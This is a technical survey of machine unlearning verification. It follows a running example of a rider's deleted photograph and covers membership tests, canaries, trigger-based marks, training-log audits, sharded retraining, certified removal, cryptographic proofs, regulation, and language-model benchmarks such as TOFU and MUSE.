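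The comparison examples may also differ from the target in ways unrelated to training. Researchers who test language models often use articles published after the model's training data ends, but those articles mention later events, and a model may respond to them differently for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem. However, it also restricts the test to data from that short period, and the developer may have stopped collecting from the source long before the cut-off. The rider would have a similar problem if she compared her photograph with pictures she took the following summer.

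The rider might get a better comparison from photographs from the same afternoon that she never published. But publication itself can make even this test unreliable. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web, but not on the books, would still rate the text as more likely with "Harry Potter" in it, because so many other pages mention him. Similarly, if a riding club had copied the rider's photograph to its own site, the company could delete the original, retrain, and still have a model trained on the picture.

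Zhang and colleagues conclude that no membership test on ordinary data can give reliable evidence about a production model. This may be slightly too strong for deletion requests, where the company has admitted to having the example and the only question is whether its influence remains. They also accept that some evidence needs no measured error rate, such as a model reproducing a long and unusual passage word for word, which chance could not plausibly explain. A classifier that chooses among ten labels cannot provide this kind of evidence because its output is not specific enough.

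### A random canary

The rider can control the false accusation rate if she prepares her photograph before the company gets it. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries that the data's owner draws at random from a known set of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the method would work like this:

1. The rider makes 1,000 copies of her photograph and adds a different faint random pattern to each.
2. She picks one copy at random, say number 417, uploads it, and keeps the others private.
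3. She decides in advance to accuse the company if number 417 is among the ten copies with the lowest loss.
4. After the company reports the deletion, she sends all 1,000 copies to the classifier and ranks them by loss.

If the company deleted the photograph and nothing else in the training data depends on her choice, the model doesn't depend on her having chosen number 417. Only ten of the 1,000 copies can be in any model's top ten, and each copy had the same chance of being the one she uploaded. The false accusation rate is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, it is at most k/N for the top k of N candidates.

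The argument holds for a single model, even one that is biased toward certain patterns, since the rider was no more likely to have picked one of those patterns than any other. She needs no retrained models, because the randomness she has to account for comes from her own choice, not from the company's training.

The rank test requires that nobody else spreads the pattern. For text on a web page, Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in the page's code, where a crawler will collect it but few people will read or quote it. Every copy of a photograph contains the pattern hidden in it, so the riding club's copy would invalidate the test.

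The bound also doesn't tell us how often the test will catch a failed deletion. Suppose the losses on the 1,000 copies follow a bell curve. If training on number 417 lowers its loss by half a standard deviation, the test will catch about 3% of ignored requests. If training lowers it by three standard deviations, the test will catch 75%. The effect of a faint pattern on one easy photograph is probably closer to half a standard deviation, or even smaller. A stronger pattern would be easier to detect, but then the rider would be testing the deletion of a picture she had made unusual on purpose.

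An unlearning method that overcorrects would raise the loss on number 417 too much and put it near the bottom of the list. The rider can allow for this by counting the five lowest and five highest losses as suspicious, which keeps the false accusation rate at 1%.

### Marks that the model is sure to learn

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer et al., 2020) describes a way to make the trace much larger. Each participating user secretly chooses four pixels and a target label at random. In part of their data, they set those pixels to a fixed value and change the label to the target. The model learns to give the target label whenever the pattern appears, and otherwise behaves almost normally.

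After asking for deletion, the user adds the pattern to n new pictures and counts how many the model gives the target label. The count follows a binomial distribution, with success probability p if the company kept her data and q if it deleted them. She can estimate p by running the same check before the request, and q by trying a different random pattern that no model has trained on. Later training data can overwrite a pattern, so Sommer and colleagues advise measuring p shortly before the request.

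The CIFAR-10 experiment divided 60,000 pictures among 500 users, 120 each. One user in 20 took part, and each of them marked half of their pictures. The model gave the target label to 95.67% of marked test pictures from users whose data it had trained on, and to 7.75% of those from users whose data it had not trained on. A user who sends 30 queries and accepts a false accusation rate of at most 0.1% accuses the company if nine or more answers are the target label. The model's accuracy on unmarked pictures was 90.54%, compared with 91.03% for a model trained without any marks.

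The miss rates that Sommer and colleagues calculate from the average values of p and q are tiny. They also estimated the chance that a single user would wrongly clear a company that had kept the data:

| Dataset | p | q | Miss rate for an average user | Chance that a single user wrongly clears the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 95.60% | 10.98% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 2.1% |
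| CIFAR-10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.04% |
| AG News (news articles) | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1% |

The last column is more realistic because the marks work better for some users than for others. When two CIFAR-10 users pooled their results, the chance of wrongly clearing the company fell to 0.1%, and with three users it was below 0.001%.

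The false accusation rate also varies between users. Sommer and colleagues found a few users whose patterns had a high success rate even though the model had never trained on their data, probably because another user had chosen a similar pattern and the same label. If such an overlap raised q to 50% for one user, an honest company would fail her test 99% of the time. To correct for this, she could use the rank test, trying 1,000 other random combinations of pattern and label on the same model and accusing the company only if hers was among the most successful. That would need 30,000 queries instead of 30, but the false accusation rate would again follow from her own random choice.

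The method needs at least a few tens of examples per user, so it does not work for someone with a single photograph. In later experiments on handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues found that a similar marking method was inadequate when less than 5% of the training set was marked but effective at 10%. The test also measures only the combined effect of the marked pictures. If the rider had hidden her unmarked photograph among 60 marked ones, a good result would suggest that the company had handled her request properly, but she would have to assume that it had treated her photograph the same way.

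### Checking one picture by looking at another

*Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents IndirectVerify, which uses one set of pictures for the deletion request and a different picture for the check. The user alters a set of "trigger" pictures so that training on them makes the model misclassify one "reaction" picture, which is not in the training set. When the company deletes the triggers, the model should classify the reaction picture correctly again.

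The user does not relabel the triggers. Instead, she makes small changes to their pixels so that a training step on them has nearly the same direction as a step that would teach the model the wrong label for the reaction picture. If Ψ is the average gradient of the altered triggers and Φ is the gradient for the reaction picture with the wrong label, she adjusts the pixels to minimise

1 − (Φ · Ψ) / (‖Φ‖ ‖Ψ‖),

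which is zero when the two directions are the same. Every ordinary training step on the triggers then also pushes the model towards the mistake.

To prepare one reaction picture, the user must know the type of network, have the computing power to calculate the changes, and alter 5% of the training set, which would be 2,500 pictures for the company's classifier. In experiments with two types of network, the models misclassified the reaction pictures before the deletion and classified them correctly after exact retraining. Altering 1% to 4% of the training data hardly affected accuracy on other pictures.

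IndirectVerify has no reported error rates, and a single reaction picture gives only one right or wrong answer. Chance in retraining could change the label of a picture near the boundary between two classes, even if the triggers were still in the data. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a hypothesis test in future work. Without one, a user cannot say how often a company that had kept her pictures would pass the check.

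Xu and colleagues also looked for natural pairs, which would need no preparation. For each of five handwritten digits that a simple model misclassified, they used influence functions to find the training digit that contributed most to the mistake, then removed it and retrained the model. The loss on the misclassified digits fell sharply and the model classified them correctly, whereas removing a random training digit had no such effect. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, removing the pictures that influence functions identified did not reduce the loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that the dataset may contain no sufficiently harmful pictures, or that the assumptions behind influence functions may fail for such a network.

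### Methods that need the weights

Two other methods work on unaltered pictures, but both require copies of the model from before and after the deletion. In *TruVRF* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the verifier is a data provider, a business that collects data from many people and sells it to companies. The provider has its own data and computing power, and its contracts require those companies to hand over their models.

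TruVRF measures how much a model changes when the verifier trains it a little further on chosen data. If θ is the model's weights before this extra training, θ′ the weights after it and α the size of the training steps, the model's sensitivity is

Σ |θ − θ′| / α.

A model that already fits a picture has little left to learn from it, so training on that picture again changes its weights less. To check a particular example, the verifier compares the unlearned model's sensitivity to that example with its sensitivity to test data. After an honest deletion the two should be about the same, because the model has trained on neither. If the company deleted other pictures instead, the model should be less sensitive to the example than to the test data.

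Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of over 90% for this check on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing and faces. But for the rider's photograph, the gap should be small even if the company kept it, because a model that has never seen the photograph already gives the right answer with high confidence and would also barely change. TruVRF can also estimate how many pictures of a class the company removed, with a deviation of 4.8% to 8.2%. On a request for 1,000 pictures, that would be an error of 48 to 82, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether one picture is missing.

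UnlearnGuard is the reconstruction method that Xu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to model inversion. A trusted third party tries to recover the example from the weights, both before and after the deletion. For certain networks that choose between two classes and have trained for long enough, the weights end up, apart from their overall scale, as a sum over the training examples:

θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇M(θ; x_i).

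Here M is the network's output, x_i is a training example, y_i is its class (+1 or −1), and λ_i is a nonnegative coefficient. The third party starts with a large set of candidate images and adjusts them until the sum reproduces the network's actual weights. Earlier work on such reconstructions typically used at least twice as many candidates as training examples, which would mean at least 100,000 for the company's classifier. If an image recovered from the model before the deletion resembles the requested example, but none recovered afterwards does, the third party concludes that the company deleted the example.

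The weight λ_i is zero for every example that is not among the closest to the boundary between the classes, so those examples cannot be recovered from the sum. UnlearnGuard adds a further step to improve the recovered images. On a set of handwritten digits, about 255 of them reached a similarity of 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, a level at which an image retains only part of the original. Xu and colleagues say this allows over 40 times as many checks as a marking method that could support ten, but 255 is about 25 times ten.

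The reported results are similarity scores, not error rates, so the chance of a wrong verdict is unknown. UnlearnGuard is also likely to work best on the examples that were already easiest to verify. The horse in fog may lie close enough to the boundary for the third party to recover it. The rider's photograph probably does not, and if the third party cannot recover it before the deletion, failing to recover it afterwards does not show that it was deleted.

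### Comparing the model before and after

If the rider can query both the original model and the new one, she can compare their confidence on her photograph. A confidence of 0.70 from the new model could be normal for a picture the model trained on, or it could be a large fall from 0.99, and the original model's confidence shows which.

The comparison also detects the simplest failure, in which the company left the model untouched. The two models will then give identical probabilities for every picture, provided the service adds no randomness of its own. Any difference means that the company has changed the model, but not that it has removed her photograph, because retraining on all 50,000 pictures would also change the probabilities.

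*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) measured how much comparing the original and unlearned models helps someone who does not know which pictures a company deleted. The attacker trains a stand-in for each model and uses the pair to learn how the probability of the correct label changes for forgotten, retained and unseen pictures. A small classifier then sorts real pictures into these three groups. The simpler alternative is to run an ordinary membership test on each model separately and combine the two results.

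The table gives the F1 score for the forgotten pictures after exact retraining. This score is high only if the attacker finds most of the forgotten pictures and is usually right when it labels a picture "forgotten".

| Dataset | Separate tests on the two models | Direct comparison of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 58.30% | 79.70% |
| CINIC-10 | 39.98% | 55.28% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 84.72% | 91.24% |

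The forgotten pictures were usually the hardest of the three groups to identify. The paper suggests that their probabilities may change too little after unlearning, especially when the company removes only a small part of the data. Since these experiments removed groups of pictures, the deletion of a single picture might be even harder to detect.

The evidence that helps the rider check the deletion also helps strangers find out about it. If someone saved the original model's answer to the horse in fog, 0.99, and later gets 0.12 from the new model, they can infer that the picture was in the training data and that its owner probably asked the company to remove it. The usual definition of unlearning doesn't protect against this, because it concerns only the model after the deletion. Even if that model is perfectly retrained and reveals nothing about the deleted picture by itself, comparing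 it with the original can reveal a great deal.

A thorough deletion may expose the person more than a less thorough one. On CIFAR-100, the F1 score for forgotten pictures was 79.70% after exact retraining and 67.81% after gradient ascent. According to the paper, approximate methods leave some of the forgotten pictures' influence in the model, so its answers to some of them change no more than its answers to retained pictures.

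People whose pictures stayed in the training set lose privacy too. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) tested how well an attacker could distinguish retained pictures from unseen ones after a company removed 5% of the training data. Confidence tends to stay stable between the original and retrained models on retained pictures and to shift on unseen ones. On a dataset of house numbers, the attack was right 82.2% of the time with both models, 68.7% with only the original and 69.6% with only the retrained one.

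The attack did even better on CIFAR-10, at 93.9% for one type of network. But retraining had lowered that network's validation accuracy from 81% to 67%, far more than one would expect from losing 5% of the data. The original and retrained models may therefore have differed for reasons unrelated to the deletion, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. The result on the house numbers is better evidence because validation accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

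Differential privacy reduced the same attack to about 52% on CIFAR-10 after exact retraining, close to guessing, but it also lowered validation accuracy by about 33%. It would also hide the change the rider was hoping to see. The company could instead show the two models only to a trusted third party, as UnlearnGuard assumes, and give the rider just the verdict. This would not stop anyone who had already saved the original model's answer to her photograph.

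## Can a deletion be proved from the training process instead?

The rider can learn little about her photograph from the classifier's answers, so she could ask the company to explain how it produced the new model. If an auditor can confirm that the company trained it on only the other 49,999 pictures, nobody has to search the model for traces of hers. But the auditor needs a way to check the company's explanation.

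### Different data, same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights alone cannot prove that an example was deleted, because training with the example and training without it can lead to the same weights.

For example, the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, and it is still 4 if we remove the 4. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell which set of numbers produced it. The weights don't even determine what a correct deletion would produce, as the threshold models of Radić and colleagues showed.

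In a neural network, each update depends on the batch only through the average of its pictures' gradients, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose the gradients of single pictures have a total variance of σ². The average over a batch of b pictures then has a variance of σ²/b, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that it lies at least ε away from the overall mean is at most

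σ² / (b ε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 pictures and 1% for batches of 10,000. So most very large batches change the weights in almost the same way, whichever pictures they contain. For the company's batches of 32, the formula gives more than 100%, which sets no limit. The theorem that Thudi and colleagues build on this formula therefore applies best to much larger batches.

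Suppose a company counts unlearning as successful if training without the photograph could have produced the resulting weights. The original weights may already meet that condition, so the company could claim success without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm. An auditor can check at most that the company ran a particular procedure.

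The argument rules out proof from the weights, but they can still be evidence. Two procedures may both produce a given model, but one may do so far more often. A model can label the horse in fog correctly whether or not it was trained on the picture, but a correct label favours training with the picture by more than eight to one.

### Checking a record of the training run

The company could also give the auditor a log of its training run, with the saved weights, the batch used at each update and the settings. The auditor repeats an update from one set of saved weights and compares the result with the next set. This scheme, called proof of learning, was designed to show who had trained a model. If every update matches and the photograph is in none of the batches, the log looks like a proof of deletion.

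Thudi and colleagues object that the check shows only that each update is plausible. Another batch could have led to nearly the same weights, so a log that passes does not prove which pictures the company used. In their tests on a small network for handwritten digits, different batches of 1,000 pictures produced updated weights that were only about 10⁻⁶ apart.

How serious this is depends on how large a difference the auditor tolerates. Baluta and colleagues would tolerate none, according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024). Computer arithmetic is deterministic, so repeating an update with the original random seeds, software and hardware should give exactly the same weights. Baluta and colleagues also proved that existing methods of substituting data cannot achieve an exact match.

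Suliman and colleagues consider this standard unrealistic when the auditor does not have the original hardware. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors often choose the order while they run. To find out how much difference is normal, Suliman and colleagues repeated honest updates and recorded the largest distance between the results:

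| Model and conditions | Same type of processor | Different processor |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, normal settings | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Digit classifier, order of operations fixed | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Low-precision number formats, which speed up training, gave much larger differences, up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

They then measured the differences that arise when the log lists the wrong pictures. If the whole batch was wrong, the difference was at least 10,000 times the largest difference with a correct log at standard precision, and about 100 times in the least precise format. An auditor who knows the normal rounding error would easily notice either. If only one picture in the batch was wrong, the difference ranged from about the size of the rounding error to nearly 100,000 times as large.

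The difference was smallest for pictures on which the model already had a low loss, because they contribute little to an update. Logs, like tests of the model's answers, are therefore least conclusive for easy examples such as the rider's photograph. But the company's original run used the photograph 80 times, and the early uses, before the model had learned to recognise horses, should be the easiest to check.

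A theoretical result also suggests that false logs are hard to produce. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that data points whose gradients closely match a given gradient are extremely rare, and conclude that false claims of unlearning are detectable in principle. This is consistent with Thudi and colleagues' theorem, which is about averages over large batches. The result may offer little protection for an easy picture late in training, because its gradient is then close to zero, as are those of many other easy pictures.

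An auditor who is too strict will reject logs from honest companies. Suppose the auditor repeats updates on one type of processor, sees differences of 10⁻⁸ and uses that as the limit. An honest company's log from a different processor could differ by 10⁻⁶ and fail.

Logs also take a lot of storage. If the company's classifier has 10 million weights of four bytes each, saving them after each of 125,000 updates takes 5 terabytes. Repeating every update takes as much computation as training, but an auditor may only need to repeat a sample. If 80 updates in the log are false and each would fail the check, an auditor who repeats 4,600 random updates, less than 4% of the run, has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten of the 80 can be distinguished from rounding error, the auditor has to repeat about 32,000 updates for the same chance.

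### What one deletion costs with 20 shards

A company can make its account easier to check by choosing a training method that limits what each example can affect. In SISA, the sharded method of Bourtoule and colleagues, the rider's photograph affects only one of 20 separate models. To delete it, the company retrains that model on its remaining 2,499 pictures, which takes 5% of the computation needed to retrain on all 49,999.

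The saved slices reduce this further. With R slices per shard, the average deletion takes a fraction

2/3 + 1/(3R)

of the work of retraining the shard. For 50 slices this is 67%, so the average deletion costs about 3.4% of a full retraining. If the photograph happens to be in the last slice, the cost is only about 0.2%.

The saving shrinks when the company handles many requests together, because they fall in different shards. If K requests are spread at random over 20 shards, the expected share of the shards that need retraining is 1 − 0.95ᴷ:

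| Requests handled together | Share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise find that the benefit lasts up to about three requests per shard. They expect real requests to cover only around one in a million training examples, based on figures for right-to-be-forgotten requests to Google.

Sharding reduces accuracy. The drop was small on simple tasks but about 19 points on ImageNet, even when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. When training started from a pretrained network and used ten shards, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about four points, counting only the model's top answer. The drop is largest when each model sees few examples of each class. In the running example, each of the 20 models would learn from about 250 horses instead of 5,000. Sharding probably affects rare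 examples most, because the horse in fog could change only one vote in 20. If memorising such examples improves accuracy, as Feldman argues, sharding removes much of that benefit.

SISA makes an auditor's job easier because 19 of the 20 models should be exactly the same as before. Only the retrained model needs a new log. If the company retrains the whole shard, that log has about 6,300 updates instead of 125,000. The auditor also needs a reliable record of how the company originally divided its data, to confirm that the photograph was never in another shard.

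SISA's guarantee assumes that people decide what to delete without looking at the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) covers requests that do depend on them. Suppose the models reveal which pictures are in which shard, and most of the people whose pictures are in one shard then ask for deletion. That shard ends up nearly empty, whereas a company that started again would divide the remaining pictures evenly. The models after deletion therefore don't have the same distribution as retrained ones. The paper proves guarantees for such requests with a variant of SISA that selects each shard independently of the others.

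### Deletion by subtraction

Some models, such as an average, are simple enough for a company to delete an example with an exact formula. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, extend this to a classifier. Filters designed before anyone has looked at the data turn each picture into a vector φ of 1,024 numbers, and a linear layer turns φ into class scores. If y is a picture's label, written as a vector, the layer's weights are

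W = (G + λI)⁻¹ B, where G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ.

The training pictures affect W only through the sums G and B. To delete the rider's photograph, the company subtracts that photograph's terms from both sums and solves for W again.

The rest of their training procedure is harder to undo because it makes all-or-nothing choices. It selects the best value of λ and assigns labels to unlabelled pictures, and a small change in W could reverse either choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far a deletion can move the scores and recheck only the choices close enough to change. In all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining, apart from rounding. For a single linear layer on 45,000 pictures, solving again from the updated sums was 52 to 70 times as fast as retraining, compared with 4 to 14 times for SISA.

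However, the classifier labeled only 49% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with the hand-designed filters. It reached 98% with features from a pretrained network, but the guarantee then covers only the data used after pretraining.

They also tested whether an outsider could detect the deletions. A membership test did no better than chance on the new model alone, but with both the old and the new model it identified a single deleted example with an AUC of 99.98%. These were small models that overfitted their data, so there was more to detect than usual. The change in the weights follows a formula that includes the deleted picture's features, so an auditor who has both models and the sums can check that the company deleted this picture and not another. Ordinary networks have no such formula, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based on outputs alone can show that such a network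 has forgotten.

### Certified removal

Exact deletion is impractical for many models, so some methods guarantee only that the unlearned model will be hard to tell from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define this as follows. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, x the deleted example and M the removal method. M provides (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

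P(M(A(D), D, x) is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without x) is in T) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The parameter ε limits how much the probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ allows for a small extra difference.

This leads directly to a limit on any test that looks for the deleted example. Let T be the set of models that the test flags. The probability on the left is then the TPR, taken over unlearned models, and the one on the right is the FPR, taken over retrained models. Therefore

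TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

For ε = 0.1 and an FPR of 1%, e^ε is 1.105, so the TPR is at most 1.105% plus δ. With δ = 0.0001, the value Guo and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit is 1.115%, so even the best possible test would barely beat guessing. The limit rises to 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* applies the same relation to individual examples, without the δ, and suggests an ε as low as 0.01 for deleted ones, which would limit the TPR to 1.01%.

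No experiment can provide a guarantee this strong. The guarantee applies to every example, even the horse in fog, and covers tests that nobody has invented yet, including tests that use the weights.

The method of Guo and colleagues works like this:

1. During training, the company adds a random term to the loss, which shifts the final weights by an unpredictable amount.
2. When a request arrives, it moves the weights by the influence-function estimate of the example's effect. This is called a Newton step.
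3. It calculates an upper limit on the error that remains and adds this to a running total.
4. When the total becomes too large for the random shift to hide, it retrains from scratch.

The random shift is necessary because even a tiny error can reveal that an example was in the training data. Suppose a model has one weight that stays at exactly zero unless a certain person's record is in the training data. If unlearning leaves that weight at 0.001, the model is very close to a retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the record was there.

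The guarantee covers linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. It can also cover a linear layer on top of a network if the network was trained on public data or with differential privacy. With a public network and a million photographs of scenes, a model that could support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 had an accuracy of 83.3%, down from 88.6%. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining the linear layer. The guarantee does not cover the company's classifier, because the whole network was trained on pictures the company may have to delete.

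Unusual examples use up the error allowance faster. Among handwritten digits, oddly shaped ones needed the largest Newton steps, and typical ones needed the smallest. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) also shows that a single Newton step is not enough for models with many parameters.

### How many deletions a model can support

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues introduced deletion capacity in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021). It is the largest number of examples a company can remove under an (ε, δ) guarantee while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the lowest achievable loss.

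One way to get the guarantee is to train with enough differential privacy to hide any group of m examples. The model then doesn't need to change when up to m examples have to be deleted. For n training examples and d parameters, this allows roughly n/√d deletions. Sekhari and colleagues showed that if the loss is convex, a method that uses the examples to be deleted can handle about n/d^(1/4). With 50,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, these formulas give 500 and 5,000 deletions. The real numbers could be quite different, because the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

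Capacity is limited even when the company can use all the remaining data, because deletions can make those data unrepresentative. Suppose a model estimates an average from 25,000 zeros and 25,000 ones, and 5,000 people whose value is one ask for deletion. The company can remove their data exactly, but its estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.44 even though the population average has not changed.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later determined exactly how the capacity of methods based on differential privacy grows. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) presents a method whose capacity for random forget sets does not shrink as the number of parameters grows. The paper also notes that, for a model with d parameters, the method of Sekhari and colleagues has to store on the order of d² numbers.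 For a network with 10 million weights, that would be 100 trillion, or about 400 terabytes.

### Proving that a method ran

The guarantees for SISA and certified removal apply only if the company used the method. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets someone check a calculation without trusting whoever performed it.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic version of this that keeps the inputs secret. The company first publishes a short digital fingerprint of its training data, which it cannot later match to different data. After the deletion, it produces a proof that a specified calculation on those data, without the rider's photograph, produced the new weights. The rider or an auditor can check the proof without seeing the other 49,999 pictures. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a system, with defences against two published ways of substituting other data for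 the deleted examples.

The main obstacle is computation. To prove a training update, the company has to express the update's additions and multiplications in a form that a verifier can check, which takes far more computation than the update itself. Even if each proof took only a minute, proving 125,000 updates would take 87 days on one machine. SISA would reduce this to four to five days, because the company would need proofs only for the retrained shard.

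Trusted hardware needs much less extra computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or change, then sign a record of which program ran on which data. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the sealed area.

With either technology, the conclusion about the photograph depends on the method that the company ran:

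| Method | What proof that it ran would establish |
|---|---|
| Full retraining | The photograph had no influence, if training started from random weights and no copy remained in the data |
| SISA | The same, if the company also proves how it first divided the data |
| Certified removal | No test can exceed the limit set by ε and δ, if the model meets the theorem's assumptions |
| An approximate method with no guarantee | Only that the company carried out the steps |

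The last case could mislead people most. A company could prove that it had run Second-order, the method that barely changed the model in Li and colleagues' tests, even though the rider's photograph might still influence the model as much as before.

Such a proof would still be useful alongside a good evaluation of the method. U-LiRA and similar tests measure how well a procedure works, and the proof would show that the company used that procedure for the model it released. The rider would then know how often the procedure succeeds on pictures like hers, but not whether it succeeded on hers.

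Thudi and colleagues add that verifiable computation is not enough, because it shows which data went into a calculation but not where the data came from. If the company has a second copy of the horse in fog from another website, it can train on that copy and still prove that it retrained without the first. The company also has to show that the model answering the public's queries is the one in the proof.

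### What regulators ask for

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles, but it specifies no test or record that would prove a model has forgotten an example. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, acknowledged in 2020 that an organisation may be unable to erase data from a model without retraining or deleting the model. In the United States, as Sekhari and colleagues note, the Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete the models it had derived from the data of people who had closed their accounts. Deleting a model removes the need to establish how much any one person's data influenced it.

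Without a common standard, companies can choose their own evidence. Xue and colleagues warn that a company could report only the checks its model passes, since the same model can pass one and fail another. A regulator could prevent this by deciding before the deletion which method the company must use and which records it must keep. Thudi and colleagues expect that verifying the training would cost too much for ordinary users, and suggest that a regulator those users trust could do it for them. One audit of the company's procedure could then serve everyone whose pictures it had deleted, including the rider.

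## Is the problem different for large language models?

For a language model, as for an image classifier, a successful deletion should produce a model that matches one trained without the example. But a single document usually has a weaker effect on a language model than a single picture has on an image classifier, and it is harder to say what information a model trained without the document would lack.

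A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that does. The training texts have no labels, so there is no class to remove. The nearest counterpart is a topic, an author or a body of texts, such as one newspaper's articles.

Suppose the rider also wrote a 500-token post about a fall from her horse, and a company trained a language model on a copy of the web that included it. OLMo 2 1B, the Allen Institute for AI's (AI2) open model with a billion weights, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. In a training set of that size, her post would be one part in 8 billion. Large language models also commonly train on each document only once, whereas the classifier trained on her photograph 80 times.

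The local newspaper may have reported the same fall in different words. A model retrained without her post could then still describe the fall, and that would be a correct result. If she wants the model to lose the facts and not just her wording, the company has to find the other accounts too. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes entity-level unlearning, which removes everything about a person, from instance-level unlearning, which removes only the answer to one question. The paper studies the first and leaves the second for future work.

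Text has one advantage for a tester. A classifier gives one probability for the correct label of a picture, but a language model gives a probability for each of the 500 tokens in the rider's post.

### Scoring forgetting over sets of texts

TOFU is a benchmark for language-model unlearning, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned existing language models, training them a little further on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, no other text can have taught the model the same facts.

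The benchmark's forget quality score compares the unlearned model with a model fine-tuned only on the other authors:

1. For each question about a forgotten author, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. If the correct answer is that an author mainly writes historical fiction, a wrong one might say romance.
2. The tester divides the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the paraphrase, after adjusting each for its length. This is the truth ratio:

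   R = [(1/5) Σ P(wrong answer)^(1/length)] / P(paraphrase)^(1/length).

   A model that learned the fact should have a low ratio.
3. The tester compares the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F_u(r) and F_r(r) are the shares of questions on which the unlearned and retrained models have a ratio of at most r, the test uses the largest gap between them:

The test statistic is D = max over r of |F_u(r) − F_r(r)|. The p-value of this test is the forget quality. A high value means that the test found no clear difference from retraining.

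The test easily recognises a method that does nothing to a large forget set. For Llama-2-7B with 20 forgotten authors, the original model's p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹. But the score provides very little information about a single text. Two forgotten authors give 40 questions, and the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the two curves are at least 13 questions apart at some point. If a method matched retraining on 39 questions and left the fortieth answer untouched, D would be at most 1/40 and the p-value would be 1, a perfect score. On a forget set with one question, any two different ratios give a D of 1 and a p-value of 1, so every method would pass.

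The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio belongs to, so if an unlearned model has forgotten too much about one author and too little about another, the two errors could cancel.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 when forgetting two authors. A later method, from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), reached 0.99. With 40 questions, a p-value of 0.99 means that the largest gap between the curves was four questions. The method therefore came close to matching retraining across the whole set, but it could still have failed on a few of the questions.

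*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used real texts instead, with BBC news articles in one experiment and the Harry Potter books in another. Its verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original when the model is given the start of a forgotten text. Its knowledge score measures how closely the model's answers to questions about the text match the reference answers. Both scores are averages over the forget set, on a scale from 0 to 100.

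A third score, PrivLeak, uses a membership test that looks at the least probable tokens in each text. It compares the test's AUC for separating forgotten texts from unseen ones with the AUC for a retrained model:

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained.

Lee and colleagues count a higher loss on the forgotten texts as a higher AUC. A large negative value therefore means that the model still fits these texts too well, and a large positive value means that it fits them suspiciously badly. These are some of the results for news:

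| Model | Verbatim score | Knowledge score | PrivLeak | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

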